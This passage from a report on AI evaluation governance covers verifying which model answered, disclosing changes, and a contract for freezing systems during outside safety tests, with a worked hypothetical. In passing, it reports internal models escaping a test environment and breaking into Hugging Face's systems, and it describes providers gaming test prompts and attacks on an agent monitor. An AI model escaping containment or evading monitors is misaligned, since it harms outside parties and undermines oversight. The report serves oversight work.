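Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An evaluator who runs a test at the 5% level every day should expect about 18 a year even if nothing changes. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by accumulating evidence over successive checks. To keep costs down, an evaluator can also run a single-token test every hour and the full set of questions after an alarm. But a new filter that acts only on dangerous requests would probably not affect the reply to a prompt such as "x", so the safety questions also need a regular schedule.

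These methods work best when the provider is not trying to defeat them. A provider that recognises the test prompts can keep the old behaviour for only those prompts. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing one set of prompts so that others can repeat the test, and keeping a second set private and changing it over time. If only the answers to the private set change, the provider may have adapted to the public one. The private prompts must look like ordinary traffic, and even then the result is only probabilistic evidence.

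### Proving which system answered

Stronger evidence requires the provider's help. *IMMACULATE* (2026) states that any practical scheme must place little burden on honest providers and keep their models confidential.

The easiest method is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same one. A developer can publish a hash of the weights and configuration before a test without revealing either. A short text such as a system prompt needs a secret random number added before hashing, or outsiders could confirm a guess at its contents. An auditor who later receives the files can recompute the hash to confirm that they are the ones the developer committed to.

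Any developer could start hashing its models today with almost no effort. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each version of a model by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall see this as proof that fixed identifiers are practical. But a hash alone does not prove which file is producing the responses customers receive, so they still have to trust Replicate to run the version they request. A hash also doesn't cover anything the developer left out of it, such as a filter on another server.

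Secure hardware can link the hash to the answers. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the computer's operator should not be able to read or alter unnoticed. It hashes the software and weights it loads and signs the result with a key tied to the hardware, a process called attestation. Customers can then check, without seeing the weights, that a signed answer came from the tested configuration. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype, tried with Llama 3.1, that runs the safety test itself in such an environment and publishes the signed result in a public registry.

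*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers secure hardware the most robust defence against substitution, if outsiders can inspect the software and obtain trustworthy hashes. Secure hardware cannot verify components outside the protected area, and customers must trust the chip's design and whoever manages the keys. The main costs are equipment and engineering. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the key-management infrastructure needed to use it at commercial scale did not yet exist for AI systems in May 2026. Secure hardware is therefore ready for trials, and probably for some high-stakes audits, before it is ready for every commercial service.

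Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The provider commits to a set of weights, then proves that those weights generated a given answer from a given input. A customer can verify the proof without learning the weights. The proof covers only the committed calculation, so a filter or system prompt outside it could still change. These proofs have been slow to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

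The same paper proposes a much faster alternative, which commits to a record of the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a small part of it for inspection. But this reveals some of the weights and intermediate values, and a customer sees only the opened part.

Full proofs have also become much faster. *Sable* (November 2026) reports proving times 40 to 64 times shorter than zkLLM's per parameter and token, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, proving 1,000 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would take roughly 15 to 24 seconds, compared with about 16 minutes for zkLLM. Sable does not yet hide the weights, but FlashProve, another system in the paper's comparison, does so at a similar rate on a much larger model, with a context of 1,024 tokens.

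Long texts are harder to prove, because the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, takes up a growing share of the work. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model layer by layer, also identifies attention as the bottleneck. At the end of 2026, a provider could plausibly prove a random sample of short answers, but proving every step of an agent's run over millions of tokens still takes too much computation.

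### Reasons for unannounced changes

Providers have good reasons to make some changes without notice. An urgent repair to a filter cannot wait for a notice period, and a detailed announcement could show attackers where to look before the repair is complete. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a filter platform on which engineers can release urgent patches without lengthy quality checks. Existing versions stay unchanged while new ones run beside them, so operators can switch back immediately. Because such a platform keeps versions separate, the provider could also announce that a filter had changed, and when, without explaining the weakness.

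Other changes are routine. Machines fail, demand rises, and companies try an update on a few customers before giving it to everyone. Separate notices for all of these could make the important ones easy to miss. Abraham and Bucknall also expect providers to object that firm rules would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their flexibility.

Their proposal replaces the vague idea of a "material change", on which many governance frameworks rely, with three triggers:

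| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark results or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A new system prompt, filter, routing rule, tool or reasoning budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

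The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the provider knows what it changed and does not have to judge whether the change matters. Anthropic's 25-word limit shows how difficult that judgement can be. Several weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality, and the 3% drop appeared only when the company ran broader tests after customers complained. A fixed disclosure period would also let the provider deploy a security fix before disclosing it.

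The other two triggers depend on thresholds that nobody has yet calibrated, and Abraham and Bucknall offer their numbers only as illustrations. A provider could also tune its system to keep its answers to the reference prompts steady while its other answers changed. The researchers therefore suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving private ones to qualified outsiders. They also propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest, since a threshold is hard to enforce if the terms of service forbid outsiders to test whether a system has crossed it.

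*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another 2026 ICML paper, shows with a proof and experiments that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably establish whether the model will stay aligned after an update. This strengthens the case for repeating safety tests.

Re-testing after each update works only if updates are separate events. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers models that would learn continuously while serving users. A published hash of such a model's weights could be out of date within minutes, and a rule requiring notice of every change would produce constant notices. Evaluators would need copies of the model saved at regular intervals, as with the poker program Libratus, and a threshold for how much the model can change before they repeat the full test.

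## A protocol for freezing, logging and disclosure

An outside evaluator can rarely prevent a developer from changing a system during a test, but the two can agree in advance on what a change will mean for the results. Chess organisers, mathematicians and a few AI evaluators have already tried most of the terms such an agreement needs. Legislators have written very little on this, so for now the terms have to come from a contract.

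### What current rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes its main promise on outside testing, that signatories will "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, according to *Best Practice*, guidance issued in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members. The code has no specific rule about changes during a test, but it arguably discourages them, because a result is hard to reproduce if the developer swapped the model halfway through.

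American state laws regulate disclosure more than testing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise how far they involved outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and reports of serious incidents. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will also require developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". That auditor checks compliance with the statute rather than testing the model. A company could replace its model every night during an outside test and still satisfy all three laws, provided its public statements were accurate.

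Federal testing is based on voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page on the body formerly called CAISI. NIST also presents its draft benchmark practices as voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews those practices, which include documenting settings, tracking results, fixing bugs, sharing transcripts and qualifying claims. They would expose many changes afterwards, but none of the practices the comment describes is a freeze on changes. The Princeton researchers recommend running every task several times, and use five runs themselves. If an evaluator spread these runs over the whole test, a sudden difference between early and late runs could also reveal an unannounced change.

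The Network's guidance comes closest to addressing the problem. It warns that a provider's configuration changes can degrade a model in ways that total scores don't show. It says evaluators who find a fault should document it, decide whether to re-run the affected parts and record what they did. But evaluators often can't see configuration changes, and the guidance doesn't require developers to announce them. It also excludes tests of safeguards and of agents, where changes during a test cause the most trouble. UK AISI expects the Network's next guidance to focus on agents.

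### Nine clauses

The table sets out a contract for an outside safety test, with a precedent for each clause and the nearest existing rule.

| Clause | Precedent | Nearest current rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer describes every part of the system under test in writing. | Configuration document, New York chess match, 2003 | Evaluators should record version, provider and settings (the Network) |
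| 2. Nothing in the description changes until the test ends, except to repair a fault or an urgent danger. | Program freeze, Bonn, 2006 | No direct rule |
| 3. Only named people may touch the system. | Limits on the operator, New York, 2003 | Evaluators must be qualified and independent (EU code) |
| 4. Both sides log what they do. | Logs after each game, New York, 2003 | Evaluators should keep full logs (the Network) |
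| 5. A working copy survives the test. | Program copies for the arbiter, 2003 and 2006 | Evaluations must be reproducible (EU code) |
| 6. Each kind of change triggers re-runs agreed beforehand. | METR's re-test of 14 models after it revised its tasks | Evaluators should consider re-running affected parts (the Network) |
| 7. The report covers every version tested. | Separate entries for two versions of o3 on ARC-AGI | Evaluators should record the settings they discarded (the Network) |
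| 8. The evaluator controls the published text, within narrow limits. | METR's reviews of both versions of a risk report | Developers summarise outsiders' involvement (SB 53) |
| 9. Every result states when it lapses. | METR's dating of its Mythos 5.2 findings | Companies update their reports on their most capable models, usually every six months (EU code) |

### Describing and freezing the system

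The description in clause 1 covers the weights, system prompt, harness, tools, safeguards, settings and host, and includes a hash of each file. Writing it should take a developer hours rather than weeks, because its engineers need the same information to run the system. The developer can give the details to the evaluator in confidence and publish only the version name and the hashes, since publishing the full description could reveal trade secrets and help attackers.

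A harder problem is a component that nobody thought to list, such as a router that sends long requests to a different machine. UK AISI reports general agreement that evaluators should test whole AI systems and not only models, but it finds no settled method for doing so. The contract should treat any unlisted component that affects the answers as part of the system from the day somebody discovers it. The evaluator's own test needs a version number too. The Network recommends a numbering scheme that distinguishes a redesign from a small addition or a bug fix, so that readers can trace each result to the version of the test that produced it.

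The freeze in clause 2 depends on how the contract defines a fault. The 2006 chess contract defined it too loosely, counting "obvious positional errors" as bugs. Clause 1 allows a narrower definition, in which a fault is a departure from the written description. For example, if the description specifies ten minutes per answer and the server cuts answers off after one, restoring the ten minutes is a repair. Improving a bad answer that the model gave with its full ten minutes does not count as a repair.

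Before a repair, the developer states in writing what is wrong and which files it will change. Afterwards, the evaluator reruns a few fixed prompts and compares the answers with those from day 1 to check that nothing else has changed. The Network suggests a similar check at the start of a test, in which evaluators compare a small exploratory run with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

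The protocol needs a separate rule for urgent dangers, because a developer can't wait for the test to end before fixing a flaw in a product already on sale. The developer can usually fix the product without changing the tested copy, since the freeze applies only to that copy. Sometimes both depend on the same filter service, so the repair affects the test too. The contract has to permit such a repair and require a new measurement after it.

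Freezing a copy ties up computing power, because machines reserved for one evaluator sit idle when the evaluator isn't using them. A more serious objection is that the evaluator may spend most of its time testing a version that no customer will ever use, so the contract should reserve the last few days of the evaluation for the release version.

Clause 3 limits who can break the freeze. The developer names one or two engineers who may work on the tested copy and turns off automatic updates to it. This is a burden for a small team because someone has to be on call. In a large company, hundreds of engineers may be able to alter shared components such as filters and routers, so critics could fairly object that a list of two names omits most of the people who can change the system. The list is still useful if the developer also states which components are shared, because the evaluator then knows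 where an unannounced change could come from.

The evaluator's staff need scrutiny as well. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. An official title does not replace such rules. The Federation of American Scientists complains that the "trusted partner" title under the US government's Executive Order 14409 has no established criteria, which makes it impossible to assess properly who deserves it.

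### Logs, copies and what remains on trust

Clause 4 requires two logs. The evaluator's log contains the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the test environment and, if another AI model graded the answers, the grader's record. The Network also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final. If the evaluator applies the label before the run starts, nobody can later dismiss an unwelcome final result as debugging. The developer's log lists every change to the system, with the time, the reason and the person responsible. If the two sides exchange a hash of their logs each evening, neither can change an earlier day's entries without the other being able to detect it.

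All this is easy to record but may take a lot of work to read. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the company's internal models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators had so much material that they had to delegate a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An evaluator with a large log therefore needs to budget for people to read a random sample and check the agents' work.

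Logging also creates a risk for the held-out test set. Every question the evaluator sends passes through the developer's servers, where staff could read it and train a later model on it. The contract can allow the developer to record times, lengths and error messages but not the text. Since the evaluator can't verify compliance from outside, it should treat any question it has used as possibly exposed and reserve unused questions for the next model.

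Under clause 5, someone keeps a working copy of everything in the description until the results lapse. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which is cheap to store but expensive to protect from theft. A neutral escrow holder would give thieves a second target, so for the most valuable models it is better for the developer to keep the files and a neutral party to keep their hashes. When the evaluator asks, the developer runs the copy again, and the hashes show whether the files have changed.

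Evaluators who are entitled to a copy of the model must also be allowed to run it. METR and Redwood could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face incident, which limited their investigation. Even with the right files, evaluators can expect to reproduce a failure rate, within the margin of error, but not each failure, because identical requests can get different answers.

Under these clauses, the evaluator must still trust that the developer used the hashed files during the test. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to grade audits by how much auditors take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice,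 as a baseline for frontier AI. They propose level 2, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A test under the nine clauses would probably reach level 1. For level 2, the evaluator would also have to examine how the company makes decisions and uses its models internally.

### Re-tests and reports

Clause 6 specifies which tests the evaluator repeats after each kind of change. After a fault is repaired, the evaluator repeats the affected tasks. After a filter change, it repeats the safeguard tests, including harmless requests that a stricter filter might block. New weights put every result in doubt, so the evaluator repeats as many tests as time allows, starting with those that matter most to the release decision.

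The parties should agree on this plan before the test, because an evaluator who chooses what to re-run after seeing the scores can repeat only the tests with disappointing results. The Network calls preregistration a best practice, and in its version evaluators document, review and approve their experiments and draft the report before they start working with the model. Preregistration can cover the tests whose scores count and the rules for re-runs, while leaving experts free to explore outside them. This addresses the objection that much of the best safety testing is improvised, since an expert looking for a jailbreak follows whatever looks promising.

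A developer could also use up an evaluator's time by making one change after another. In the New York chess match, the Junior team's clock kept running during repairs. An equivalent rule for evaluations would add a day to the test for every day of re-runs the developer causes. Companies will resist this if it threatens a launch date. If the date can't move, the report has to list what the evaluator did not have time to repeat.

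Clause 7 is meant to prevent selective reporting, and existing reports suggest that it would change a lot. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure disclosure rather than test quality, so a low score doesn't mean that anything improper happened. But readers most need the information on access, resources and integrity to judge whether the developer influenced a test. An audit card would add it to every report, along with the evaluators' identity, the methods and any outside review.

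The gaps are as large for ordinary benchmark scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects public results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

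A better template would not necessarily reveal a change during the test. Reuel and colleagues' framework has a category for adaptations made while a test is running, but their tool leaves these to linked records such as preregistrations, because published reports rarely mention them. In their comparison of earlier templates, they find that STREAM, a reporting standard that began with chemical and biological tests, partially covers reporting but includes no data on individual runs. The simplest improvement would be to add a compulsory field to any of these templates, headed "changes during the test", for the date, the reason and the results affected. If there were no changes, the evaluator would have to write "none", which, unlike an omission, is a claim that others can check.

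AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) introduced Evals-Consensus, a preregistered project that seeks broader agreement on such practices. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's replies. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the project has published its first guidance, which recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it. Agreement on documentation would make clause 7 much easier to adopt. A freeze may take longer to win general support because it is a greater burden on developers than paperwork.

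Developers have a reasonable objection to reporting every version. If public reports include faults that developers fixed before launch, developers may wait and give evaluators only a polished version, and early warnings like Apollo's about Claude Opus 4 would become rarer. One solution is to separate informal feedback from formal testing. During the informal phase, the evaluator reports weaknesses privately, and the public report gives only the dates and the number of versions. Once the formal test begins, the public report covers every version tested.

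Clause 8 gives the evaluator control of the text. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer see the report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator should state whether the redactions matter to its conclusions, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* helps to define "narrow" by listing three things to withhold from the public: dangerous test questions, attack methods that would help criminals, and questions that developers could train on. The list does not include findings that would merely embarrass the developer. Evaluators can still share the sensitive parts with the developer or with trusted government bodies.

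Where testing is voluntary, this clause could lead a company to refuse the test because it can't veto the report. A redacted report is more useful than none, so a compromise is to specify the permitted reasons for redaction and a deadline, such as five working days, after which the evaluator may publish. Some findings are too urgent to wait that long. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or a similar body, and to the government if that fails.

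### Expiry dates and continuous monitoring

A result can lapse even if the developer changes nothing. Suppose a model fails a hacking test in March, and in June someone publishes a harness that lets it pass. The March result is still an accurate record of that test, but it no longer supports the claim that the model can't do the task. Clause 9 therefore needs triggers for changes outside the system as well as inside it. Staufer and colleagues give substantial further training, new components and a new context of use as examples of "obsolescence criteria". Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them fails.

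If the triggers are too sensitive, every routine update will void the report and customers will have no valid evidence. Triggers work better when attached to individual results, so that a new filter voids only the results obtained with the old one. An expiry date, perhaps six months after the test, covers changes that nobody noticed.

Some researchers would go further and replace occasional tests with continuous ones. Brundage and colleagues ask for "living assessments, not stale PDFs". *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that AI governance should depend on ongoing evaluation grounded in law rather than on isolated technical tests. The argument is strong because a freeze produces precise knowledge about a system that may exist for only a few weeks. A freeze also leaves out whatever happens inside the company, where developers use models that outsiders never test.

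Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In the first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues now recommend permanent assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter, and would accept periodic visits of flexible length only as an interim measure. At a minimum, the evaluators would examine how the company monitors its agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development.

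A freeze would make little sense for much of that work. Nobody can suspend a company's operations for 15 days, and an evaluator who wants to know whether staff respond to alarms has to watch them over time. A freeze makes more sense for measuring a failure rate, which can take hundreds of prompts for each version. A system that changes every two days may never stay the same long enough for a test that also involves expert attackers. Continuous monitoring would show that something had changed but would have no reliable baseline for comparison.

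Monitoring methods are also not yet mature. NIST (2026) studied the monitoring of deployed AI systems through three workshops and a literature review, and reported gaps, barriers and repeated calls for more guidance. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also adopt its assumptions, which is one reason for the cooling-off periods and for using more than one evaluation group.

Brundage and colleagues' scheme combines the approaches. Auditors would periodically make deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. They would also review major events when they happen and monitor fast-changing parts automatically. A freeze fits into this scheme as the way to carry out each measurement. Evaluators testing a particular model's abilities or safeguards should therefore insist on a frozen copy, then use monitoring to decide how long the result remains valid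 and when to repeat the test.

### Three changes in 15 days

In a hypothetical test, an outside evaluator has 15 working days with an unreleased model. The evaluator plans to run 240 hacking tasks, 40 a day, with the filter off to measure what the model can do. It will also send 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests with the filter on, and two experts will search for a universal jailbreak.

**Access fault on day 4.** The evaluator has attempted 120 tasks. The model solved 54 and failed 42, and the server cut off the other 24 after one minute, although the description specified a ten-minute limit. The developer gives notice and restores the ten-minute limit. The fixed prompts produce the same kind of answers as before, so the evaluator accepts the change as a repair.

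The evaluator keeps the results of the 96 completed attempts and repeats only the 24 recorded in the log as cut off. The model solves 12 of these. It then solves 66 of the remaining 120 tasks by the end of day 7, which brings its score to 132 out of 240, or 55%. Counting the cut-off tasks as failures would have given 50%. Repeating the 42 ordinary failures as well would have been just as wrong, because retrying only the tasks the model had failed could raise its score but never lower it. If one in six of those retries had succeeded, the score would have risen to 58%.

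By day 7, the model has answered 24 of the 300 harmful requests (8%) and refused 9 of the 300 harmless ones (3%). The evaluator has sent the 24 failures to the developer. On day 8, the developer tightens the filter under the exception for urgent dangers, because a product already on sale uses the same filter service. The capability score is unaffected, since the evaluator measured it with the filter off. The two results measured with the filter on now apply only to the old filter, so the evaluator has to run those tests again.

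The new filter lets through 6 of the same 300 harmful requests, down from 24, but the developer had seen those 24 failures. The evaluator therefore sends 150 fresh requests, and the new filter lets through 9 (6%). The evaluator then asks the developer to run the old filter, from the preserved copy, on the same 150 requests, and it lets through 12 (8%). The new filter blocks five requests that the old one misses and misses two that the old one blocks. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the test does not show that the new filter is better against unfamiliar attacks.

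Refusals of harmless requests have risen from 9 to 21 out of 300. The new system refused 14 requests that the old one answered and answered two that the old one refused, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Without the old copy and the harmless requests, the evaluator would have reported a large improvement and missed the increase in refusals for ordinary users. From day 9 to day 11, the experts spend 30 hours attacking the new filter and find no universal jailbreak.

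On day 12, the developer offers a new checkpoint, the one it intends to release. Under the freeze, the developer can't replace the old checkpoint unless the evaluator agrees. The evaluator switches because the counted tests on the old checkpoint are complete and customers will use the new one. Running all 240 tasks would take six days and only four days remain, so the evaluator draws 120 at random, as the contract provides. The new checkpoint solves 72 of them (60%), and the old one had solved 66 (55%). The difference of five points has a margin of error of about eight points, so the new checkpoint could be anywhere from about three points worse to 13 points better, and a safety officer shouldn't treat the old 55% as an upper limit.

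With the new filter, the new checkpoint answers 11 (7%) of the 150 harmful requests that the developer has not seen and refuses 20 of the 300 harmless ones. The experts have only eight more hours for testing, and again find no universal jailbreak.

| Result | Standing on day 15 |
|---|---|
| Old checkpoint, filter off: 132 of 240 tasks | Stands for the old checkpoint |
| Old checkpoint, old filter: 24 of 300 harmful requests answered | Stands as a dated finding |
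| Old checkpoint, new filter: 6 of 300 harmful requests answered | Shows only that the repair works on familiar requests |
| Old checkpoint, new filter: 9 of 150 fresh requests answered | Stands as a dated finding |
| Old checkpoint, new filter: no universal jailbreak in 30 hours | Stands, but does not carry over to the new checkpoint |
| New checkpoint, filter off: 72 of 120 tasks | Stands, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 68% |
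| New checkpoint, new filter: 11 of 150 harmful requests answered | Stands, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 13% |
| New checkpoint, new filter: no universal jailbreak in 8 hours | Stands, but is weak evidence |

The evaluator must not add the two searches together and report 38 hours without a jailbreak, because nobody attacked either system for that long. The first page of the report could read:

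> The evaluator tested two checkpoints and two filters over 15 days. On day 4 the developer fixed a faulty time limit, and the evaluator repeated the 24 tasks it had cut short. On day 8 the developer changed the filter after the evaluator had sent the developer 24 successful attacks. On day 12 the developer supplied the checkpoint it plans to release. The evaluator repeated half the hacking tasks on that checkpoint, but had only 8 hours to search for a universal jailbreak, compared with 30 hours on the earlier one. The results for the release checkpoint expire after six months. The hacking result expires sooner if the weights change or a stronger harness appears, and the safeguard results expire sooner if the weights, system prompt or filter change.

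The changes added 144 task attempts (60%) to the planned 240, yet the most important search was still too short. A contract that extended the test for delays caused by the developer could have given the experts another 22 hours with the release checkpoint. If the launch date made that impossible, the developer could have avoided much of the problem by supplying that checkpoint earlier. Publishing that the experts had 8 hours with it instead of 30 gives the developer a reason to do so next time.
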